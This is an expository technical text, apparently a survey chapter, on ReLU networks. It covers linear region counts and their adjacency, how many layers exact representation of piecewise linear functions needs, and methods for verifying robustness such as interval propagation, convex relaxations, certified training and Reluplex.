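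With one input, it is easy to see why depth by itself does not raise the expected number of pieces. Write a unit's pre-activation as g(x) + b, where b is its random bias. The unit switches on or off where g(x) = −b. Over a short stretch of input of length ε, g changes by roughly |g′|·ε, so the chance that −b falls within that range is at most |g′|·ε times the highest density of the bias distribution. The expected number of switches per unit of length is therefore at most the typical slope of g times that density. A unit in the tenth layer switches no more often than one in the first unless its g is steeper, and N units switch at most N times a constant.

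The tent map avoids this limit because its slopes double with every layer. The tenth layer receives a function of slope ±512, which crosses the threshold at 1/2 512 times. Standard methods for choosing random initial weights are designed to prevent this kind of growth.

One layer with the same number of units can have a region count of the same order as the bound, so by this measure a typical deep network gains nothing from its depth at the start of training. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the count stayed in line with the bound during training too, even when the networks had to memorise their data, a task that should favour as many activation patterns as possible. They concluded that current methods may be unable to realise the full expressive power of deep networks. The number of regions can still be large, because the input dimension is in the exponent of the bound.

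### How the regions fit together

Some facts about how the regions are arranged hold even though, for most networks, nobody can list them all. Gaines and Bi treat the regions as the nodes of a graph and connect two of them if they share a face. Crossing a face switches exactly one unit on or off. They prove that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width or depth. Mathematicians had known this since 1991 for hyperplane arrangements, and hence for one layer, but that proof does not carry over to the bent boundaries of deeper networks.

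The new proof counts regions and borders as units are added to the network. Suppose a network has R regions and B borders between them. Each border separates two regions, so a region has 2B/R neighbours on average. Suppose we then add a unit to the last layer. Its boundary has p flat pieces, which meet at the q places where it crosses earlier boundaries. Each flat piece cuts a region in two and is itself a new border, and each crossing cuts an old border in two. The network now has R + p regions and B + p + q borders.

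In the example network, the first two units give four regions and four borders. The third unit's boundary has three segments and two bends, which makes 4 + 3 = 7 regions and 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 borders. The average number of neighbours is 18/7, or about 2.6, well below the limit of 4. In the ring example by Gaines and Bi, the three lines give seven regions and nine borders. The ring adds six segments and six crossings, which makes 13 regions and 21 borders, with an average of about 3.2 neighbours.

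The limit follows by induction. Assume B ≤ dR before the new unit arrives. The new boundary is itself a map of flat pieces with one dimension fewer, so q ≤ (d − 1)p. Then

B + p + q ≤ dR + p + (d − 1)p = d(R + p)

and the average is still at most 2d. In a grid of cubes every cube away from the edge has exactly 2d neighbours, and Gaines and Bi show that the average approaches this value as networks grow. They also give a lower limit, which applies to every single region: it has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of first-layer units. In the example this is 2, and the regions 000, 101 and 011 have exactly two neighbours each.

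They also show that if a network has ℓ hidden layers of at most m units, one can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, regardless of the input dimension. A straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once, so these hyperplanes divide it into at most m + 1 segments. Along each segment the second-layer pre-activations are affine, so each second-layer unit switches at most once, and the segment splits into at most m + 1 shorter ones. Each further layer splits the segments in the same way. For the example network the bound is 3² = 9, but the longest path needed, such as the one from 000 to 111, takes three crossings.

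Ten units in one layer on ten inputs can form 1,024 regions, but a straight line between any two of them crosses at most ten boundaries.

Gaines and Bi also examined networks trained on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets. The average number of neighbours quickly approached 2d as the networks grew. The distribution of neighbour counts had a single peak just below 2d and a longer tail towards high values. Regions containing data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones, which the theorems do not predict.

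### How hard exact counting is, and what a count measures

The cutting procedure from the previous section gives an exact count, but its running time grows with the number of regions, and a much faster method probably doesn't exist. Stargalla and colleagues proved in 2025 that counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is hard. Under some of the six definitions of a region, the count needs only polynomial memory, though it may take more than polynomial time. The hard one-layer cases must involve special weights, because the formula above gives the count directly for hyperplanes in general position.

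Researchers have often used the number of regions to measure how complex a network's function is. The maximum number is informative about an architecture, since a layer of 20 units cannot produce a function with 1,024 pieces on a line. The count is a much weaker measure of a particular network, because it ignores how much the slope changes from one region to the next. Adding 0.001·ReLU(x2) to the output of the example network changes the output by at most 0.001, yet the new boundary, the line x2 = 0, cuts three regions in two. This raises the number of activation regions from seven to ten and the number of linear regions from five to eight. Multiplying all the output weights by a millionth makes the function almost constant but leaves the count unchanged. Two networks can also have the same count even if one has most of its regions near the data and the other has most of them where no data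 occur.

### Every continuous piecewise linear function is a ReLU network

So far we have gone from networks to functions. The converse also holds: for every continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces, some ReLU network computes exactly that function. With one input, one hidden layer is enough, with one unit for each change of slope. Along the line x2 = 0.2, for example, the slope of the example network's output changes three times, by 1, 1 and −2. The sum

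y = ReLU(x1 + 0.2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

reproduces it.

With two inputs this recipe fails, because a function can bend along only part of a line. The function max(0, x1, x2) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. One of them is the lower half of the vertical axis, where x1 equals 0 and x2 is smaller. On the upper half of that axis x2 is the largest, and the function is smooth. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit changes the slope by the same amount all along a line, so the function would have to bend along the whole axis or not at all. So no network with one hidden layer can compute this function, as Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017.

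The general construction uses maxima. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form

± max(a1(x), …, a_(d+1)(x))

in which every a is affine. The output of the example network is such a sum of maxima, although one of them has four entries where the theorem promises a version with at most three:

y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) − max(1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2x1) + 1

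The remaining step is to compute a maximum with ReLUs. For two numbers, the identity used for max pooling needs one hidden layer of three units, one for the difference and two to carry the linear term. For more numbers, we can take the maximum of each pair, then pair up the results and repeat, using one hidden layer per round. This takes two layers for four numbers, three for eight, and log2 n, rounded up, for n numbers. Arora, Basu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that log2(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, that is ten layers.

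All this concerns exact equality on the whole input space. Theorems from around 1990 show that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded set.

### How many layers exact representation needs

Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network can compute the maximum of n numbers with fewer layers than the tournament. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in 2025 with a network that computes the maximum of five numbers using two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three.

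Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, took this to twelve numbers by computer search. They looked for a weighted sum of blocks of the form

max(sum of k pairwise maxima, sum of k other pairwise maxima)

Each block needs only two hidden layers, one for the pairwise maxima and one for the outer maximum. The hard part is finding weights that make all the unwanted bends cancel. The maximum does not depend on the order of the inputs, so Rueß and colleagues averaged each block over all orderings. They then only had to check inputs sorted from smallest to largest, where the maximum is the last number and each pairwise maximum is the later of its two entries. On these inputs, every block becomes a combination of linear terms and ReLUs of linear terms. The ReLUs have to cancel and the linear terms have to add up to the last number,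 which gives a system of linear equations.

For six numbers, four types of block solve the system. For twelve, the search had over 12 million types to choose from and the solution uses 16,536 of them. A separate program confirmed the results in exact arithmetic. Thirteen numbers exceeded the available computing power. By feeding such networks into one another, Rueß and colleagues also got more out of each further layer, as a comparison of the largest number of inputs shows:

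| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently used a similar search to find different solutions for the maximum of five to eight numbers. In August 2026 they still called it completely open whether a constant number of layers is always enough. In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers can represent the maximum of any number of inputs, and therefore every continuous piecewise linear function. One hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, so two is the minimum.

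Their proof translates functions into shapes. The maximum of several linear functions corresponds to the polytope whose corners are the lists of coefficients. Adding two functions means adding their shapes point by point, and taking their maximum means forming the smallest convex shape that contains both. The maximum of two linear functions gives a line segment, so one hidden layer gives sums of segments, such as parallelograms and boxes, and differences between such sums. A second layer can add a tip to a box to make a pyramid. The maximum of n numbers gives a simplex, a shape with n corners, such as a triangle for n = 3 or a tetrahedron for n = 4. The task is to assemble a simplex from pyramids over boxes, some with negative weights.

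Cutting a shape into pieces costs no extra layers, because the function of the whole equals the sum of the functions of the pieces, corrected for the overlaps. A segment from 0 to 2, for instance, consists of the segments from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, which share the point 1. In terms of functions,

max(0, 2x) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x) − x

In the more concrete of the paper's two proofs, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of n, centre it on the origin and cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For n = 3, this divides the large triangle into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. In general, the pieces with n − 1 positive coordinates are copies of the original simplex, and the others reduce to shapes of lower dimension. They then construct a signed collection of pyramids that covers each piece with a weight that depends only on its number of positive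 coordinates. Apart from lower-dimensional shapes, the collection amounts to n! copies of the simplex, up to sign, so they divide by n!. The lower-dimensional shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, for which earlier steps of the induction already gave two-layer networks.

The paper is a recent preprint, but the evidence for the theorem is strong. Its two proofs use different methods, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the concrete proof. Brunck and colleagues also know of two concurrent proofs, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and one by Zimmermann, who credits their proof as inspiration. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, proposed the constructions behind the main steps of the concrete proof and wrote the Lean version. Brunck and colleagues checked that the Lean definitions and statements were the right ones.

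### Which lower bounds still stand

Several earlier theorems require the number of layers to grow with n, but only for restricted networks, so they are consistent with the new result. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved the original conjecture for networks whose weights are whole numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert allowed fractions whose denominators are powers of a fixed number N. They showed that if p is a prime that does not divide N, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least log_p n hidden layers, rounded up. For decimal fractions, N is 10 and the smallest such prime is 3, so computing the maximum of ten numbers takes at least three hidden layers.

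A network with two hidden layers must therefore use weights whose denominators include every prime up to about √n as a factor, and dividing by n! meets this requirement. Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so the smallest prime that does not divide them is again 3. Even with error-free arithmetic, a network with two hidden layers and such weights cannot compute the exact maximum of ten or more numbers.

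Other results restrict the shape of the functions inside the network. Valerdi proved the conjecture for input-convex networks, which are built so that their output is always a convex function of the input. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho showed that networks that bend only where two inputs are equal, as the maximum itself does, need a depth that grows at least in proportion to log log n to compute the maximum. Without such restrictions, the only known lower bound is two.

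### What the missing layers cost

Two layers are enough only if they can be very wide. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives explicit formulas for the widths of one such network. The width of the first layer grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs, and that of the second grows faster than exponentially. The tournament, by comparison, needs three units for each pairwise maximum and two to carry an unpaired number into the next round.

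| Numbers compared | First layer, Zimmermann | Second layer, Zimmermann | Tournament, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 314 | 9 |
| 6 | 22 | 315,872 | 17 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion | 31 |

*A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a much smaller two-layer network for the maximum of six numbers, with 17 units in the first hidden layer and 41 in the second. Zimmermann's first layer is close to optimal for large n, since the first layer of any such network must grow with the square of n. He found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with n, so nobody knows yet whether the enormous widths are necessary or result from the current constructions.

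## Bounding a node's value over a whole set of inputs

Within one activation region, every node is an affine function of the input, so its largest and smallest values there are easy to find. But a practical network has too many regions to check one by one, so most methods compute a single range for each node over the whole input set. This range may be wider than necessary, but it must contain every value the node can take.

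### Properties and why tests cannot prove them

A property of a network is a statement that the output satisfies a given condition for every input in a given set. For the example network, one property is that y is at most 1 whenever x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1.

The property researchers study most is robustness to small changes in the input. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. It is robust at a correctly classified image if it also picks the right class for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small number ε. Ordinary networks often fail this test, and researchers call the altered images that fool them adversarial examples.

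We can check a classifier's robustness by bounding the values of nodes. For each wrong class, the margin is the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. This is a weighted sum of the scores, so one more affine unit can compute it. If every margin has a positive lower bound over the set of altered images, the classifier is robust at the original image.

Tests on sample inputs cannot prove a property, because the input set is infinite and the failures may occupy a tiny part of it. Suppose we add the term 200·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98) to the example network's output. The output at the corner (1, 1) becomes 5, so the property above is false. But the extra unit is active on only 1/20,000 of the square, and a test with 1,000 random inputs would miss that region about 95% of the time.

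An attack is a more directed search for failures. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the error, and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. In the modified example this search usually gets stuck, because the output is constant at 1 over almost a third of the square, so the gradient there is zero. Attacks can disprove robustness but cannot prove it, as Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*.

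Attacks miss failures in practice too. Salman, Yang and colleagues studied a network with 500 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, PGD made the network fail on 11.51% of the test images, while an exact solver found failures on at least 14.36%.

### Interval propagation

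The simplest way to bound every node is interval propagation. It starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each unit from the ranges of the units before it, layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, then adds the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it uses the upper bound of the input for positive weights and the lower bound for negative ones. ReLU never decreases, so a range from l to u becomes a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

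In the example network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2]. This gives

- s = h1 + h2 in [0, 4]
- z3 = s − 1 in [−1, 3]
- h3 in [0, 3]
- y = s − h3 in [−3, 4]

The true ranges are [0, 2] for s and [0, 1] for y. The bound s ≤ 4 would be reached only if h1 and h2 both equaled 2, but h1 is 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). The bound y ≥ −3 would be reached only if s were 0 while h3 was 3, but h3 is computed from s. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) gives neglected dependencies like these as the general reason intervals are too wide.

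Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never certifies a false property, but it is incomplete because it can fail to certify a true one. Here it cannot prove that y is at most 1.

### The triangle relaxation

To keep track of dependencies, we can bound each unit's output by a linear function of its pre-activation instead of by a number. Suppose earlier calculations have shown that a unit's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable, and its output is either z or zero over the whole input set. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The graph of ReLU between l and u then has a corner, and the smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle:

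- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). A larger, simpler set that contains all the true input-output pairs, like this triangle, is called a relaxation. Any bound that holds on the triangle also holds for the real unit.

The upper line is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Li and colleagues compare a unit with range [−2, 18] to one with range [−4, 4]. By this formula, the largest gap is 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, so a wider range does not always give a looser relaxation.

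Once a triangle has replaced every unstable unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard algorithm for linear programs can find the exact maximum of any node over the relaxed set. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for the first two units, so

h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1

h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1

s ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The input x2 cancels because z1 contains +x2 and z2 contains −x2. Interval bounds don't capture this cancellation, so they give only s ≤ 4.

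### Backward substitution

A linear program for every unit takes too long in a large network. CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods from 2018 and 2019, replace it with direct substitution. They keep the upper line of the triangle but use a single lower line, h ≥ αz, in place of the two lower sides. This line is valid for every slope α from 0 to 1, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. An upper bound on a node then takes four steps:

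1. Write the node as a weighted sum of the outputs h of the previous layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable h with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative. Replace each stable h with z or 0.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, and collect the terms that contain the same output.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest.

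For a lower bound, the upper and lower lines swap places in the second step, and the last step takes the smallest value. The second step needs l and u for every unit, so the method bounds the layers in order, with a separate backward pass for each. Salman and colleagues note that the running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

The derivation of s ≤ 3 above was a backward substitution. Using h ≥ 0 for both units gives the lower bound s ≥ 0. So z3 lies between −1 and 2, and the third unit is unstable.

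The output is y = s − h3. For an upper bound on y, h3 has weight −1, so we replace it with its lower line α(s − 1):

y ≤ s − α(s − 1) = (1 − α)s + α

Since s is at most 3, the bound is 3 − 2α. It is 3 when α = 0 and 1 when α = 1, and the latter is exact. At α = 1 the terms in s cancel, so the loose bound on s has no effect.

For a lower bound on y, we replace h3 with its upper line, which is 2(z3 + 1)/3 = 2s/3:

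y ≥ s − 2s/3 = s/3 ≥ 0

This bound is also exact. The last step uses s ≥ 0, which follows from using slope 0 for the first two units. With slope 1 for both, s ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1, and the bound on y drops to −2/3.

The choice of slopes can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds. Some earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For the third unit that slope is 2/3, which gives y ≤ 5/3. CROWN and DeepPoly adapt the slope to l and u to reduce the error of the lower line. One way is to minimise the area between the lower line and ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. This area is smallest at α = 1 if u > −l, and at α = 0 if u < −l. For the third unit, this rule gives α = 1 and the exact bound. For the first two units, l = −u, so both slopes give the same area, but only slope 0 gives the exact lower bound on y.

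A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. In the example the upper bound is 3 − 2α, so each step raises α until it reaches 1. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the procedure can stop at any time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states that α-CROWN's results are competitive with those of linear programs and that it runs efficiently on graphics processors.

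| Node | Intervals | Backward substitution, best slopes | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| s | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| z3 | [−1, 3] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| y | [−3, 4] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

### Why the bounds get worse with depth

Intervals can become much too wide even when no unit is unstable. Suppose each of ten layers turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), with biases large enough to keep every unit active. Two such layers give (2a, 2b) plus a constant, so all ten layers widen the true range 32-fold. Interval propagation doubles the width at every layer, so it widens the range 1,024-fold. Backward substitution is exact here because it only combines affine formulas.

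With unstable units, backward substitution also accumulates error. A loose bound in one layer widens the computed range of z in the next, which enlarges the triangle there and loosens the bounds in later layers. In the example, the largest gap for the third unit's upper line is 1/2 with the true range of z3, 2/3 with the range from the triangles, and 3/4 with the range from intervals.

The triangles also lose the dependence between units in the same layer. At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 both equal 1, but the triangles allow each to be as large as 1.5. The relaxation lets both be 1.5 at once, which is how s reaches 3.

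### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that many of the fast verifiers available in 2019 shared a limit on how tight their bounds could be. These verifiers relaxed each nonlinear unit separately, using only a lower and an upper bound on its pre-activation. No such method can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every unit, with the tightest pre-activation ranges that the same program can supply. Salman and colleagues also proved that this limit applies to verifiers that search for the best lower bound directly by solving a dual problem.

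They then measured how much the limit mattered. They solved a linear program for every unit and every test image on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for networks that classify handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 100 units. A network's robust error is the percentage of test images for which some allowed change, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. The exact solver had a time limit, so it often gave only a range. The fast method in the last column works much like backward substitution with slopes fixed in advance.

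| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, best triangle program | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 4.09 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best possible triangle program failed to certify at least 27% of the images even though the network was robust at them. It took vastly more computation than the fast method but improved on it by only about ten percentage points. Salman and colleagues also compared the largest ε that the programs could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD found a failure, using ten images from each dataset. For digit networks not trained for tight bounds, the PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times the certified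 value. Part of that gap may exist because PGD can miss the smallest harmful change.

These experiments relied on one relaxation of the whole problem. Leading verifiers now split the problem into cases when the bounds are too weak, but they still compute the bounds for each case with the methods described above.

### Relaxing several units together

A method can get past this barrier if it uses more information than the separate range of each pre-activation. For example, it can still treat one unit at a time but relate that unit's output to each of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes this approach and reports a fast algorithm that proves more than any method subject to the barrier can.

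The maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 shows why this helps. A network can compute it as x2 + h, where h = ReLU(x1 − x2). The pre-activation lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle gives h ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This bounds the maximum by (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5. But h is also at most 1 − x2, because neither input exceeds 1. Adding this constraint lowers the bound to x2 + (1 − x2) = 1, which is the largest value the maximum can take.

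Another option is to bound several units jointly. In the example network, s is a convex function of the input, so over the square it cannot rise above a plane that matches it at all four corners. It equals 0 at the two left corners and 2 at the two right ones, and therefore

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

This gives the exact bound s ≤ 2, whereas the two separate triangles gave s ≤ x1 + 2. The joint constraint works because z1 + z2 = 2x1 can never exceed 2. If we knew only that z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], both could be 2 at once, and no valid joint constraint would improve on the two triangles.

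### The universal barrier

Joint constraints can involve any number of units, so it was natural to hope that enough of them would always give exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they do not. Their simplest counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with

z1 = −x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5

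z2 = −x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5

The remaining layers compute |h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the input (−1, 1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 2. When both units are active, h1 + h2 = −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. So h1 and h2 can never both be 1, and the smallest possible output is 1.

A convex relaxation that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the remaining layers output 0. If the method relaxes one layer at a time, constraints from later layers cannot remove this false point, so the computed lower bound is at most 0, even if the method considers all the units in a layer together.

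The general theorem covers every method that describes the possible values by linear constraints and solves the resulting linear program exactly, without splitting the input set into cases. A constraint may involve all the units in a block of neighbouring layers, and the constraints for each block may be the tightest possible. The block length must be fixed in advance, either as a number of layers or as a fraction of the network's depth smaller than 1. For every such method, every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose computed bound is wrong by at least T.

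The proof for longer blocks adds layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no block covers both the part of the network that produces the false point and the part that reacts to it. Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can also be arbitrarily large, which matters because multiplying the output weights by a large number is enough to make T large. Blocks as deep as the whole network give exact bounds, but computing them is no easier than the original problem.

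The theorem shows only that each method fails on some network, so a particular trained network may still be easy to bound. How easy also depends on the way the network is written. Mao and colleagues prove that for any network and input set, another network computes the same function on that set and has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their construction adds a step that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, which must be known beforehand.

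For one fixed input set, clipping makes even plain intervals exact. The example network's output can be written as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

which is again min(s, 1). Intervals give s in [0, 4], so 1 − s lies in [−3, 1], its ReLU in [0, 1], and y in [0, 1]. The original form of the same function gave [−3, 4].

### Joint bounds for a few selected units

Joint constraints take a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) considers constraints on a group of d units in which each unit has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are nonzero. There are 3^d − 2d − 1 such combinations of coefficients, or 4 for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four.

 

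Shmuel and Katz therefore generate joint constraints for only two or three units at a time. Their method first runs DeepPoly, then estimates how much the remaining uncertainty about each unstable unit affects the output. It picks the units with the largest estimated effect from one layer. To tighten each joint constraint, it computes the constraint for every on/off combination of the chosen units and keeps the weakest, which is valid in all cases. A linear program then uses the new constraints to narrow the ranges of the other units.

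They built this into Marabou, a verifier that then splits the problem into cases, and tested it on 344 robustness questions about digit classifiers, with a time limit of just under four hours each. Marabou answered 301 questions with the selected joint constraints, 202 with DeepPoly alone, and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all unstable units. The gain varied a lot between networks. On an eight-layer network of leaky ReLUs, the selected constraints raised the number of questions answered from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a network that combines ReLU, sign and maximum units, they made no difference. On one network with multiplication and softmax layers, Marabou answered all 36 questions with joint constraints for nearly all unstable units, but only 29 with the selected ones.

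### Training a network for tight bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds, so one can also train a network to have tight bounds, which is called certified training. For each training image, the procedure computes lower bounds on the margins over all allowed changes and calculates the error as if the margins were that low. The result is at least as large as the true worst-case error. The bounds consist of ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of this error and training can reduce it.

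Most current methods use plain intervals for this, even though intervals are the loosest bounds described here. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that interval propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods. Loose bounds are less of a problem in training than in verification, because the weights can adapt to them. The half-width of a unit's interval before ReLU is the sum of its inputs' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Training therefore favours small weights, and units that stay inactive for every allowed change, since their intervals after ReLU have zero width. It discourages large weights of opposite sign whose effects are meant to cancel.

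The last row of the table from Salman and colleagues shows the effect. The network in that row was trained with a bound based on linear programs. The fast method gave an upper bound of 18.32% on its robust error, close to the true value of 14.45%. The exact solver also finished within its time limit on this network, which it often failed to do on the others.

Training for tight bounds lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With the same architecture, ordinary training gave an error of 2.05%, while training for tight bounds gave 4.09% at ε = 0.1, 15.72% at 0.2, 39.22% at 0.3 and 67.97% at 0.4. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can be robust to that.

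Newer methods soften the trade-off by mixing in errors on adversarial examples. SABR propagates intervals for only a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the error on an adversarial example and the error computed from intervals. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) compared these two methods with two older ones on small colour photographs. They searched automatically for good training settings and recorded the range of trade-offs between accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, the percentage of images that a network classifies correctly and provably robustly.

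Networks from certified training are still generally far less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks, but poor settings had exaggerated the gap. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with each pixel allowed to change by up to ε = 2/255, better settings raised the accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method, on unaltered images by nearly 6% over the best published results. The newer methods remained ahead at this ε. At 8/255 all four methods were broadly comparable, and the two older ones gave the best guarantees among networks with high accuracy on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger ε has stalled.

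Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by the results on the test images. When the team chose the settings on separate images instead, every method's range of trade-offs became strictly worse.

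## Deciding a property exactly by fixing which units are active

In the example network, the triangle relaxation shows only that s is at most 3, which is too loose to decide whether s ever exceeds 2.5. Given enough time, a complete verifier decides every such question by either proving the property or finding a counterexample, which is an allowed input that violates it. This is possible for ReLU networks because the network is affine once we know which units are active.

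### One linear program for each pattern

Only the first two units affect s. If both are active, s = 2x1, and the inputs with this pattern satisfy two linear inequalities. The largest value of s for the pattern is therefore the solution of a linear program:

maximise 2x1

subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0, −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

The program uses ≥ where the definition of an active unit has >, which only adds points on the boundary, where neighbouring formulas agree. The maximum of s is 2 if both units are active, 2 if only one of them is, and 0 if neither is. So s never exceeds 2, and solving four linear programs proves that s ≤ 2.5.

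Each linear program is easy to solve, even with thousands of variables, but 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90. Most never occur, and some methods list only the ones that do, but a large network has too many even of these. A practical verifier therefore has to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. Here the proposed solution is the activation pattern of a counterexample, and solving one linear program is enough to check it. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists.

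The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT we have a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r" and look for true and false values that satisfy all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(q − p − r)

outputs 1 if q is true and p and r are false, which is the only way to violate this clause, and 0 for all other true/false values. With one such unit for each clause, the sum V of their outputs is the number of violated clauses.

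A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to 1/2 would make V zero without solving anything, so the network also needs a penalty for such values. For each variable, the expression

ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

equals p up to 1/2 and 1 − p after that, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Let B be the sum of these expressions and let the network output 1 − V − B. Neither V nor B is ever negative, so the output reaches 1 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is violated. The property "the output is always below 1" is therefore true exactly when the clauses have no solution, and a fast verifier would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. One hidden layer is enough for this.

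The theorem concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test questions that encode random 3-SAT problems in a similar way, with up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. Four of the competing programs answered all 100 correctly.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues introduced in the same paper, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. It treats the pre-activation z and the output h of each unit as separate variables and first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If a unit violates h = ReLU(z), Reluplex changes one of the two values to repair the unit and then restores the linear constraints. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only if the unit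 has needed repair several times, so many units never need to be split.

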